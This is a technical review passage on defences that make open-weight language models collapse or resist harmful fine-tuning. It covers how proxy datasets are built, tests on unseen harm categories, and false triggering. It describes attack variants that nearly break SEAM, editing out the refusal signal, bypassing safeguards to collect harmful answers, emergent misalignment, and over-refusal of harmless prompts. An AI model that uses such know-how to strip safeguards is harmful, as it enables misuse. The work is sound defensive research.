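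After Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 500 harmful examples, a classifier flagged 11.3% of its answers as harmful when it was protected with CTRAP, compared with 65.5% when it had only ordinary safety training. But they assumed that a company fine-tunes the model for its customers and controls the training. Their attacks used a low learning rate and changed only a small set of added weights. Someone who has downloaded the model can raise the learning rate and change all the weights, so these results don't show how well CTRAP would protect published weights.

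*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful prompt with a well-written answer to some other question. For example, the model might learn to answer a question about how to bully a child with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. Building this dataset doesn't require harmful answers, and training on it doesn't require simulating an attack. If an attacker later fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, the model becomes less likely to give the answers it learned from SDD. Chen and colleagues argue that, because those were good answers to ordinary questions, the attack should damage the model's ability to write good answers in general. Their proof shows only that this can happen under certain conditions.

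In their tests, 100 harmful examples were enough to make the chat version of Llama 2 give the most harmful kind of answer to 80% of test prompts. With SDD, that share was 0%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%, fell from 47.0% to 29.3%. SDD was less effective on the base version of Llama 2, which hasn't had chat or safety training. There, 18.1% of answers were the most harmful kind, against 43.3% without protection. In the same tests, the share with TAR rose from 3.3% to 56.7% after ten harmful examples.

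The methods therefore need different kinds of data.

| Method | How it uses the proxy | Harmful data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | Simulates fine-tuning and penalises success at every step | Images; for a classifier, the simulated fine-tuning needs labels, but only one of the two losses does |
| RMU | Turns the model's representations of the subject into noise | Text about the subject |
| RepNoise | Turns the model's representations of harmful answers into noise | Prompts and harmful answers |
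| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning and raises the loss afterwards | Text about the subject, or prompts and harmful answers |
| SEAM | Sets the harmful gradient against the benign one, unlearns the answers and trains refusals | Prompts and harmful answers |
| CTRAP | Looks one harmful step ahead and trains for collapse there | Prompts and harmful answers |
| SDD | Pairs the prompts with unrelated good answers | Prompts only |

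### Assembling the dataset

A defender following SEAM's recipe collects 4,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers, 4,000 refusals to the same prompts, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with good answers. The standard training run takes 500 steps, each with eight examples of each kind, so it goes through the dataset once.

Building a proxy dataset starts with a list of harms. Wang, Zhu and Wang used BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories, including animal abuse. A defender who uses a ready-made list should check it against the misuse they expect, since a broad category such as fraud may contain nothing like the scam they have in mind. They must also decide how many examples to take from each category. A random sample can include very few examples from a rare category, so Chen and colleagues took equal numbers from all 14, or about 570 each in a set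 of 8,000.

For SEAM and CTRAP, each prompt then needs an answer that helps with the harm. Training on a harmful question with a harmless answer wouldn't teach the model anything useful to an attacker, so its gradient would be a poor approximation of the attack's gradient.

The examples should also vary in wording and format. BeaverTails consists of questions and answers, but an attacker might train on long conversations, instruction manuals or finished scam messages. There is some evidence that variety helps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, asked a language model to write textbook chapters on a subject and used them to train other models to forget it. They asked for the chapters directly in one version, and in another they first had the model list subtopics and key points for readers at four levels, from primary school to PhD.

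The more detailed instructions produced biosecurity texts that shared fewer phrases, and a score combining forgetting with general ability rose from 14.2 to 17.8. The cybersecurity texts also became more varied, but the score barely changed, from 16.9 to 17.3.

Wang, Zhu and Wang gave the 4,000 harmful prompts to GPT-4o and used its replies as the refusals. Without these refusals, SEAM's training reduced the model's general ability almost to the level of random guessing before any attack.

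Refusals that are too alike can make a model easier to attack. In one test, Wang, Zhu and Wang edited SEAM's weights directly to remove the internal signal associated with refusing, without any harmful fine-tuning, and the model started to comply with harmful requests. Further training on 500 examples with more varied refusals made this attack much less successful.

A defender using SDD needs unrelated answers instead, and must check that they are unrelated. A question about making a bomb could by chance be paired with an answer about synthesizing nitroglycerin. Chen and colleagues measured how similar each prompt and answer were in meaning, and drew a new answer when the similarity was too high. For defenders who also want a clear refusal, they tried adding a fixed refusal sentence before the unrelated answer, and this protected the model about as well.

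The ordinary data is easy to find, but choosing which data to use is hard. SEAM uses 4,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. It uses their gradient to determine which abilities harmful training will destroy, not to train the model to answer them better. If the examples include no programming, for instance, an attacker's model might break down in conversation and still write working code. Wang, Zhu and Wang leave it to future work to find the ordinary data that does the most damage. CTRAP uses 5,000 conversations from the UltraChat collection both to keep the model from learning to refuse everything and to represent the conversation on which it should collapse.

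The harmful and ordinary data may also overlap. If the proxy covers dangerous chemistry and the ordinary set contains a lot of safe chemistry, the gradients from the two sets will partly reflect the same skills. It could then be hard to make the gradients point in opposite directions without harming the model's chemistry skills from the start.

Finally, the defender should set aside some of the harmful data for testing before training. Wang, Zhu and Wang ran their main attacks with BeaverTails examples that SEAM hadn't used, and in a separate experiment held back seven whole categories. Holding back categories better imitates misuse that the defender hasn't foreseen.

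It helps to hold back two groups of misuse categories, one for choosing settings and another for the final test. CTRAP's results depend on the size of its simulated step. With a step of 0.1, the classifier flagged 2.2% of answers after an attack, compared with 8.4% to 12.2% for the other four sizes that Yi and colleagues tried. A defender has to run trial attacks to find the best value, and a category used in those trials can no longer stand in for an unforeseen misuse.

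### When real examples are too dangerous or too rare

For some harms, the defender can't use this method. To block help with biological weapons, SEAM would need thousands of questions with working answers. Anyone who wrote them would create much of the danger the block is meant to prevent, and few people could check whether the answers were right. For other harms, the examples themselves are illegal to possess.

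SDD avoids part of the problem because it needs only the questions. Another option is to use text about the surrounding subject, which is how researchers have built most proxies for weapons-related knowledge. The best known come from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge released with RMU. According to Zhu and colleagues, its creators first described the threat, then chose subfields and kinds of knowledge, found good databases and filtered them for relevant documents. This takes experts, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

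TAR used a simpler process for cybersecurity, collecting text from relevant sources and filtering it by length or keyword. When Zhu and colleagues used this set with RMU on a Mistral model, the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, compared with 48.2% when they used the WMDP set. But the expert-built WMDP set didn't always preserve more of the model's mathematics ability. With another training method on the same model, the score fell to 3.7% with the WMDP set and 21.9% with TAR's.

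Language models can also write the text, so the defender has to supply only the name of the subject. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini divide a subject into 10 subtopics and write 20 key points on each subtopic for each of the four levels of reader, for a total of 800 points. The model then wrote five chapters on each point, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions after forgetting. Guessing would give about 25%. RR is the training method behind Circuit Breakers, and ELM is another method for erasing knowledge. The last column uses a simpler dataset, for which GPT-4o-mini only listed key facts.

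| Model and method | Before | Expert set | Written textbook | List of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 67.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 45.7% |
| Mistral, RR | 67.5% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| Mistral, ELM | 67.5% | 32.3% | 34.0% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 27.8% | 49.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3, RR | 71.0% | 29.2% | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3, ELM | 71.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 51.3% |

Zhu and colleagues describe their textbooks as comparable to the expert sets. That is fair for Mistral, but Llama 3 kept about half of its advantage over guessing after unlearning with RMU and the textbook. When they counted general ability as well as forgetting, the expert biosecurity set did better in five of six comparisons. In cybersecurity, the textbook and expert set scored within a point of each other in four of six.

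The defender may not need a stronger model to write the text. Mistral's own textbooks worked at least as well as those from GPT-4o-mini, although Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity set. This makes some sense, because a model can write only from the knowledge it contains, which is what the defender wants to remove. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model can add knowledge it never had.

Generated text can work better than the real material. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to forget the Harry Potter novels, using either excerpts or a generated textbook about them. With RMU on Mistral, both reduced accuracy on questions about the novels to about 25%, but the excerpts cut general ability by 37.9% and the textbook by 1.3%. The textbook had the better combined score with every model and method.

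These results have two limits for a defender with no examples of the misuse. Zhu and colleagues tested the models straight after forgetting, without fine-tuning them on harmful data, so the results don't show whether a written proxy would help a model resist an attacker. They also used the WMDP questions to choose each method's settings, which a defender couldn't do for a harm that has no such benchmark.

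Using text about a whole subject as a proxy is also risky for methods that make the model collapse. If SEAM's harmful gradient came from ordinary biology papers, a biologist who fine-tuned the model on similar papers could trigger the collapse. This becomes more likely the more closely the proxy resembles legitimate science.

Defenders would benefit from knowing in advance which proxy will work. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) compares datasets by how far their average meaning lies from that of the target subject. In biosecurity, the set made with the paper's own method, BiForget, was closer than the textbook or a set filtered from existing text. Measuring this distance requires a sample of the target subject. In a separate test, where models had to forget specific facts, the paper reports that BiForget's advantage over official data shrank as the amount of data to forget grew.

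Zhu and colleagues asked two large language models which of two texts was more relevant to the subject. Both rated the generated biosecurity textbook as more relevant than the expert set, although the expert set had given better results in most of the comparisons. A proxy dataset that is rated more relevant can therefore produce a less effective block.

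## Testing whether degradation reaches data the defender never saw

A defender can easily check that a model fails on the data it was trained to fail on. To learn whether the model would also fail on an attacker's data, the defender has to keep some harmful data out of training and attack the model with it. The less the held-back data resemble the training data, the more the defender can learn about misuse nobody foresaw.

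The table lists four kinds of test, from the one that should be easiest to pass to the hardest. The examples assume the defender trained on one collection of scam messages.

| What is new to the defender | Example | Methods discussed below |
|---|---|---|
| The samples | Other messages from the same collection | SOPHON, CTRAP, RepNoise, SEAM |
| The dataset | Scam messages that another group collected | RepNoise |
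| The category of harm | Instructions for making weapons | RepNoise, SEAM |
| The task or the training method | Picking out likely victims, or training by reinforcement learning | SOPHON, SEAM |

New samples leave the discrepancy and joint error in the lower bound on error unchanged, a new dataset can increase the discrepancy, and a new task can increase both. Degradation would therefore be expected to reach new samples most easily and new tasks least easily, but RepNoise's results contradict this order.

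### New samples of the same dataset

SOPHON's main results come from the easiest test, because Deng and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker different halves of each blocked training set. For CIFAR-10, each would get 25,000 photographs of the same ten classes. (The step counts don't quite fit this description. The attacker takes 250 steps of 200 images per pass, which makes 50,000 images, the whole training set. If the attacker did use all of it, the defender had already trained on half of those images, and the test was easier still.)

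They ran this test on five image collections: the photographs of CIFAR-10, CINIC and STL, and the digits of MNIST and SVHN. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, the protected models scored between 8.8% and 19.6%, close to guessing. On CINIC, an unprotected model scored 74.4% and a network trained from scratch scored 51.3%. The corresponding scores on STL were 71.7% and 46.3%.

Deng and colleagues describe only experiments in which the attacker's data come from the collection that the defender blocked. They could have run a harder test with the same collections and little extra work. STL, like CIFAR-10, contains ten classes of animals and vehicles, so they could have blocked CIFAR-10 and given the attacker STL. For their image generator, they had two separate collections of faces and could have blocked one and given the attacker the other.

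CTRAP's low scores after harmful fine-tuning also come from this kind of test. Yi and colleagues say that their attacks use examples that are not in the defender's training set but come from the same distribution. The defender had 5,000 harmful examples, and the attacker had between 100 and 500 others.

Even on the easiest test, two groups can get conflicting results for one method. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, describes training the defence on 5,000 random examples from BeaverTails and attacking it with 5,000 others. At three learning rates, the harmfulness score stayed between 0.08 and 0.12 (8% to 12% on the scale used for SEAM). When Yi and colleagues protected Gemma 2 with RepNoise and attacked it with 500 harmful examples, a classifier flagged 62.6% of its answers, compared with 65.5% for a model with only ordinary safety training.

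The two groups measured harm differently, and Yi and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have weakened RepNoise. Still, a defender who followed the published method without running their own test could have released a model with almost no protection.

### A new dataset for the same harm

RepNoise did well on unseen categories of harm. Its developers withheld five of BeaverTails' 14 categories from the defence, then attacked the model with 1,000 examples from the withheld data. They report separate scores for crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit content. Across the three learning rates, the highest score was 0.14, for violence, and sexually explicit content never scored above 0.01.

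Despite these results, RepNoise does not always block harms absent from the defender's data. *Representation Noising* also reports that the defence is ineffective when the attacker's examples come from HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, likewise concludes that even minor shifts in the data can make RepNoise nearly useless.

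So RepNoise generalised better to a new category within the same dataset than to a new dataset. This makes sense if the defence learned features common to all of BeaverTails. Questions about violence and privacy differ in subject, but if one project collected them in the same way, they may be alike in length, phrasing and style of answer. An attacker who writes their own examples won't reproduce those features.

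The HEx-PHI result doesn't show which difference broke the defence, because the two datasets may differ in the harms they cover as well as in their wording. A defender can separate the two effects by testing a category that both datasets include, such as privacy violations. The defender could train on some of the BeaverTails privacy questions, then attack once with other BeaverTails privacy questions and once with those from HEx-PHI. If only the second attack succeeds, the defence failed because the questions came from a different dataset. Repeating both attacks on a model trained on no privacy questions would show how much a new category further weakens the defence.

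### SEAM's test on seven unseen categories

Wang, Zhu and Wang ran a similar test on SEAM, the method that makes harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. They built the defence from the first seven BeaverTails categories and attacked it only with examples from the other seven. The table compares this test with their usual one, in which the attacker uses new examples from the categories used to build the defence.

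| Learning rate | Unprotected, unseen categories: harmfulness | SEAM, unseen categories: harmfulness | SEAM, unseen categories: zero-shot | SEAM, familiar categories: harmfulness | SEAM, familiar categories: zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
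| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the four higher learning rates, the block clearly worked on the unseen categories. Unprotected models became very harmful, while the SEAM models scored at most 1.5%. At the highest rate, SEAM's zero-shot score fell to 26.6%, as it did with the seen categories.

At the lowest rate, however, the model had a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a zero-shot score of 49.7%, which meets the paper's definition of a compromised model (harmfulness above 10% and zero-shot above 30%). Wang, Zhu and Wang nevertheless describe SEAM as effective in unseen domains and don't discuss this case.

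The model was only slightly over the limit, but the attack was also weak. It raised the unprotected model's harmfulness to 27.1%, compared with 47.3% when the attacker used familiar categories at the same learning rate. SEAM's harmfulness score was 43% of the unprotected model's on unseen categories and about 5% on familiar ones. A low learning rate also preserves the model's general ability, which gives an attacker good reason to choose one.

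The collapse also came later. At a rate of 0.0001, SEAM's zero-shot score was 33.7% after the attack with unseen categories and 25.8% after the attack with familiar ones. This would be consistent with the trap working less well when the attacker's gradient differs from the one the defender trained against, but the paper doesn't report the gradients for this test.

Several details make the 11.7% hard to interpret:

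- Wang, Zhu and Wang repeated the familiar-category test 20 times and found a standard deviation of 0.7 points at the lowest rate. They give no such figure for the unseen categories, so another run might have ended below 10%.
- They attacked with all seven categories at once and report one score. If every category counts equally, seven categories at 11.7% give that average, but so do six at 2% and one at 70%. In the second case, the block has failed completely for one kind of harm.
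- They normally measure harmfulness on test questions from BeaverTails as a whole, and they don't mention using only the attacker's categories here. If the questions covered all 14, the score mixes harms that SEAM had trained on with harms it hadn't.

### Why a block might reach other kinds of harm

If a model needs the same weights to produce many kinds of harmful answer, training it to collapse on some kinds could also affect the others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such weights by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero and seeing what the model can no longer do.

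They first collected harmful answers from versions of each model whose safeguards they had bypassed. They then scored every weight $w$ by

$$I(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right]$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer. Setting $w$ to zero changes this loss by roughly $-I(w)$. For example, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of −0.01, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, then spared any that also mattered for ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection.

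The remaining weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion. Removing them greatly reduced harmful answers in a Llama model and two Qwen models, even when the researchers disabled refusals or wrote the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The models mostly kept their general ability, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing the next weights in the ranking or a random selection of similar size did not have the same effect.

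To test whether different harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one category and tested the pruned model on another. They removed examples that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the categories were malware and privacy violations. Pruning based on malware alone substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pair of categories gave a similar result. The weights selected for malware also overlapped considerably with those for physical harm, while the weights for a harmful category hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

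This may explain why SEAM works on unseen categories. If malware and hate speech depend on some of the same weights, their gradients may be similar enough for a trap built with one to work against the other. But Orgad and colleagues studied pruned models, which have no trap, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The recovered answers sometimes only imitated harmful content and had no usable substance. The researchers present the work as insight into models, not as a defence ready for use.

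The shared weights also seem to depend on safety training. They were easier to separate from the rest of the model after it had been trained to refuse harmful requests than before. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the researchers couldn't separate them after disabling refusals. A defender who publishes a model before safety training therefore has less reason to expect a block to spread from one harm to another.

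There is also less reason to expect degradation to reach unseen misuse that depends on specialist knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, they couldn't remove it without damaging other abilities. A model's ability to comply with a request for a weapon design may share weights with its ability to write hate speech, but its knowledge of the chemistry needed for the design probably doesn't.

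Another of their experiments is closer to a defender's problem because it prunes the model before fine-tuning. It tests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Orgad and colleagues removed weights that contribute to this spread, then trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The bad behaviour spread less, often even when they had identified the weights using a different subject from the one they trained on. But the models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on, which may be all an attacker wants.

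### A new task or training method

An attacker can also apply an unfamiliar training setup to data the defender has already seen. SOPHON resisted the optimiser in its main test but failed against two others after longer training. Wang, Zhu and Wang tried many attack variations against SEAM, and several came close to compromising it.

| Attack on SEAM | Harmfulness | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
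| Learning rate of 0.000005 for 2,500 steps | 9.7% | 40.5% |
| Learning rate of 0.000001 for 12,500 steps | 9.9% | 39.2% |
| One harmful example in five, the rest ordinary | 9.5% | 50.8% |
| Extra training term to preserve ordinary ability | 9.4% | 44.6% |

All four results fall just short of the 10% limit, so whether SEAM passes these tests depends on where the limit is set. The protection is still considerable, since the unprotected model scored 76.6% with one harmful example in five. The slow attacks also destroyed the model if they went on too long. After 50,000 steps at either learning rate, harmfulness was zero and the zero-shot score was about 25%.

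These attacks all used harmful examples from the same dataset as the defence. At the lowest learning rate in the category test, the harmfulness score was nine points higher with unseen categories than with familiar ones. Testing a slow or diluted attack on unseen categories would therefore be more informative than testing each condition separately.

An attacker can also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores or preferences for its answers instead of on examples to copy. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a Reverse Preference Attack, which uses this kind of training to make a model harmful and is hard for existing defences to resist. A defender who has prepared only for ordinary fine-tuning should test against such an attack before claiming that a model resists training in general.

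None of the SEAM attacks changes the task itself. A defender can easily test such a change with an image classifier by blocking gender classification, then giving the attacker the same photographs with labels for age. If the defender has blocked a language model from writing scam messages, the attacker could train it to sort real messages by how likely their authors are to fall for a scam.

Wang, Zhu and Wang also tried to repair a SEAM model after it had collapsed. They trained it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, using ordinary data, harmful data or a mixture. The zero-shot score rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%, about half the original score. This result matters less for published weights, because an attacker who breaks one copy can start again from the downloaded file with a lower learning rate and keep whichever version works.

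### Setting up the test

RepNoise failed on HEx-PHI, so a defender should hold out both whole categories of harm and a second dataset that covers some of the same harms as the first. They should also remove training examples that partly belong to a held-out category, as Orgad and colleagues did.

With 14 categories, a defender can train 14 models, leaving out a different category each time, or leave out larger groups. Leaving out one at a time gives a score for every category, but it is a fairly easy test because closely related harms stay in the training data. For example, violence may not be very new to a model trained on terrorism. Leaving out related categories together makes the test more like misuse that nobody foresaw.

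The defender should attack each held-out category separately and report the worst result alongside the average. The attacks should cover a range of learning rates, since a block that holds at high rates may fail at low ones, as SEAM's did. The defender should also run each attack on an unprotected model. If that model doesn't become harmful, the attack was too weak to test the block.

The defender should choose settings on a separate group of categories and use strong trial attacks there, because settings that perform alike under a moderate attack can differ widely under a stronger one. For example, after a moderate attack on SEAM, a gradient-term weight of 0.0001 gave a harmfulness score of 3.3%, and the standard weight of 0.01 gave 3.1%. After a stronger attack, the scores were 67.5% and 0.2%.

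If the defender then trains the released model on every category they have, no held-out category remains to test it with. The earlier tests are evidence about the method, and the defender has to assume that the released model behaves similarly. The defender could instead leave a few categories out of the released model's training, which allows a direct test but may leave those harms less well blocked.

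### What seven successes are worth

Suppose a defender attacks a model with seven held-out categories, one at a time, and all seven attacks fail. Let $u$ be the share of all harm categories that would get past the block. If the defender drew the seven at random, the chance of seeing no failure of the block is $(1-u)^7$. The largest share that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

$$u=1-0.05^{1/7}\approx0.35$$

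At 95% confidence, the defender can therefore conclude only that the block fails on at most 35% of categories. If the block failed on one of the seven, this limit would rise to 52%.

Testing more categories lowers the limit slowly. With no failures, it takes 14 categories to reach 19%, 29 to reach 10% and 59 to reach 5%. BeaverTails has only 14, and the defender needs some of them for training.

The calculation also assumes that the defender drew the categories at random from all the misuses that matter. That isn't possible with any list, because a list contains only harms that someone has thought of. Categories from one dataset may also succeed or fail together because they share a style, in which case seven successes are weaker evidence than seven independent ones. The SEAM result doesn't support even the 35% figure, because Wang, Zhu and Wang used the first seven categories for defence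 instead of drawing them at random, and they report one combined attack instead of seven separate ones.

### Repeating the attack

Training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so the same attack can fail in one run and succeed in another. This probably happened when Deng and colleagues attacked SOPHON with the Adagrad optimiser.

Suppose each run of an attack has a 20% chance of success. A defender who runs it five times has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, and can test the resulting models to find one that works. So the defender should repeat every attack with several random seeds and report the attacker's best run as well as the average.

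To find out whether the method is reliable, a defender should repeat both the defence and the attacks with different seeds. If the defender has already chosen a model to publish, only the attacks on that model need repeating.

### Measuring how much data the attacker needs

A protected model that resists 100 harmful examples may not resist 10,000. Ding and colleagues therefore summarise their comparison with training from scratch across a range of data sizes. They plot the accuracies of the protected model and the new network against the amount of blocked data on a logarithmic scale and take the area between the two curves. With base-10 logarithms, this is

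$$A=\int\big[a_{\text{protected}}(n)-a_{\text{scratch}}(n)\big]\,d(\log_{10}n)$$

where $a_{\text{protected}}(n)$ and $a_{\text{scratch}}(n)$ are the accuracies after training on $n$ examples. A positive area means that the attacker gains from starting with the protected model. A negative area means that they would do better, on the whole, to start from scratch.

For example, suppose the protected model reaches 40%, 70% and 90% accuracy with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and a network trained from scratch reaches 20%, 65% and 92%. The gaps are 0.20, 0.05 and −0.02. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of $0.125+0.015=0.14$, so the model still helps the attacker, mostly when data are scarce.

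Ding and colleagues used this measure to test their method, non-transferable pruning, which removes weights that matter for the blocked domain. They report an average area of −0.54. The twenty pairs of digit collections in their main comparison average −0.40, and four of them are positive. The two worst cases, which a defender most needs to know about, are not visible in the average. Blocking SVHN in a model trained on SYN-D gives an area of 0.50, and blocking SYN-D in a model trained on SVHN gives 0.51. They point out that both collections contain coloured digits and are very similar.

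The area can hide a weakness in the same way. If the gaps were 0.10, −0.05 and −0.20, the area would be −0.10, yet an attacker with only 100 examples would still gain ten points. The defender should look at the whole curve, especially at the amount of data a real attacker is likely to have.

For language models, training from scratch is too weak a comparison. Nobody can teach an untrained network to write convincing scam messages from 1,000 examples alone, so almost any protected model that still works would look helpful to the attacker. A better comparison is the best unprotected model the attacker could download. The defender can fine-tune both models on the same harmful datasets, of several sizes, and check whether the protected model ever performs the harmful task better than the unprotected one.

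## Checking for false triggering on nearby permitted uses

The defender has to fine-tune the model on legitimate data as well as harmful data, because attacks can't reveal that a block is too broad. A model that collapsed whenever anyone fine-tuned it would resist every harmful dataset the defender tried, but it would be useless to the people the developer published the weights for. The most informative legitimate data come from work that resembles the misuse, such as toxicology for a model that blocks help with poisoning. This test is easier to prepare than an attack, because the defender can usually find examples of legitimate work even when nobody has examples of the misuse.

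### When the permitted data change

Source-only NTL aims to lower accuracy on every domain except the permitted one, so it treats a harmless change in the inputs like misuse. Wang and colleagues count it as a success that their MNIST classifier misread most USPS digits, even though the task is the same in both collections. If a bank trained the classifier on forms from one scanner and then bought a different scanner, a failure like this would be a fault. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) found that NTL widely impairs models on domains absent from their training, even those that differ only slightly from the permitted data.

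New users can change the inputs as much as new equipment can. For example, some people write a seven with a bar through it. If the training data has no barred sevens, the image generator may have produced them as stand-in data, and in that case the classifier will have learned to misread them.

Before training, the defender should list the changes that permitted inputs are likely to undergo and leave those changes out when making the stand-in data for misuse. H-NTL, for example, trains a classifier to fail on blurred copies of permitted images, so the classifier may also fail on permitted photos taken through a smudged lens.

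After training, the defender can test the model on photographs of the same objects taken with another camera or in different light. The defender should also test an ordinary classifier trained on the same images, because it will lose some accuracy too. If the ordinary classifier falls from 98% to 90% and the model with the block falls from 97% to 40%, the change in camera or light accounts for about 8 points of the second model's loss and the block for the other 49.

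### When harmful and legitimate data share topics or wording

A proxy dataset also causes false triggering because its harmful answers have a topic, a vocabulary and a format, as well as content that helps someone do harm. The defender wants only that content to trigger the block, but the gradient reflects all of these features. The block can therefore trigger on a poison centre's case notes, which share the topic of a harmful answer about poisons, or on a programmer's question about how to kill a process, which shares only a word with a question about murder.

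Chat models already make this mistake when they refuse harmless requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on standard tests but also makes models refuse some harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces some of these refusals to the training answers, which contain a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. A Llama 3.1 model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a house and refused a harmless question with similar wording. When trained only on the rationales, the model still refused the first request but answered the second by talking about balloons. SEAM's proxy dataset contains 4,000 refusals, so their wording could have a similar effect.

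A wrong refusal costs the user one answer, and they can rephrase the question. A false trigger during fine-tuning can ruin the whole model.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have some of the same effects as harmful fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues trained three models on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, and then gave them harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose to 0.30 for the Llama model and to 0.20 and 0.22 for the two Qwen models. When the researchers first pruned the weights linked to harmful answers, it reached only 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15. A defence that reacts to updates in a harmful direction might therefore react slightly to Dolly, and more strongly to data closer to the proxy.

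For SEAM, a defender can screen for false triggering before fine-tuning. A small training step on a user's data, harmful or not, damages the model if its gradient opposes the gradient on ordinary data. Wang, Zhu and Wang plotted gradients for 100 batches of harmful data and 100 of ordinary data, and found that SEAM had pushed the two groups in opposite directions. A defender could add batches of toxicology data to the same plot and see which group they fall nearer to. The plot covers only the first step of training, so the defender would still need to run a full test after a good result.

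One experiment suggests the trap may be broad. When Wang, Zhu and Wang added random noise to an attacker's gradients, the model still collapsed, with zero-shot scores between 24.3% and 25.4%. They conclude that SEAM doesn't depend on precise gradient directions. This makes SEAM harder to evade, but it also suggests that data needn't match the proxy exactly to trigger it. The comparison with legitimate data is loose, however, because random noise averages out over many steps, while toxicology data would keep pushing the model in one direction.

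### SEAM on ordinary tasks

Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned protected and unprotected versions of Llama 2 on several harmless datasets. The last three rows are groups of subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Fine-tuning data | Unprotected model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (whether a film review is positive) | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| AGNEWS (the topic of a news article) | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 18.8% | 17.3% |
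| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| MMLU, mathematics and logic | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| MMLU, medicine | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| MMLU, law and politics | 52.8% | 53.5% |

SEAM never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points, which is good for most people who fine-tune models. But film reviews and school mathematics are far from the harms in SEAM's proxy dataset, so the results on these tests would probably have been just as good if the block covered all of toxicology. The medical questions are closer, but they cover subjects such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and psychology. None of the three groups includes MMLU's sections on virology and computer security.

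SEAM's training can weaken a model for everyone who downloads it, including people who run it without fine-tuning. It lowered Llama 2's zero-shot score only from 51.6% to 50.8%, but it lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score from 61.5% to 55.2%.

### Legitimate data with some harmful examples

A legitimate dataset may contain harmful material that its owner has missed. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Antibody* that customers of fine-tuning services may upload harmful examples intentionally or unintentionally. For instance, a company that trains a support assistant on old chat logs may leave in threats and insults.

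Wang, Zhu and Wang mixed harmful examples into Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They meant this as an attack, but it also shows what might happen to a company that carelessly leaves harmful examples in its training data. SEAM's zero-shot score was 50.9% before fine-tuning, 52.6% after training on data that were 5% harmful, and 50.8% after training on data that were 20% harmful. The paper describes a gradual loss of ability that grows with the harmful share, but these scores show almost no loss.

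The conditions were mild, though. At the learning rate used, 0.00005, even purely harmful data lowered the zero-shot score only to 42.7%. The harmless part of the mixture also came from the same collection that SEAM uses to represent ordinary ability, so it directly counteracted the damage.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the harmful share of the data and $c$ the cosine similarity of the harmful and ordinary gradients. If the ordinary gradient has length 1 and the harmful one length $r$, one training step at a learning rate of $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by about

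$$\Delta L_{\text{benign}}\approx-\eta\,\big[(1-p)+p\,r\,c\big]$$

Damage begins when the expression in brackets becomes negative. With $r=1$ and $c=-0.5$, this happens when the harmful share passes 67%. At a 20% share, the expression is $0.8-0.1=0.7$, so the model should keep improving at ordinary tasks. SEAM makes the model bad at harmful answers, which may make the harmful gradient longer. If it were five times as long as the ordinary one ($r=5$) and $c$ stayed the same, damage would begin at a share of 29%.

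So a company with a few insults in its chat logs probably won't trigger the degradation by mistake. The result is much weaker evidence about a team of content moderators, because most of their examples may contain harmful text.
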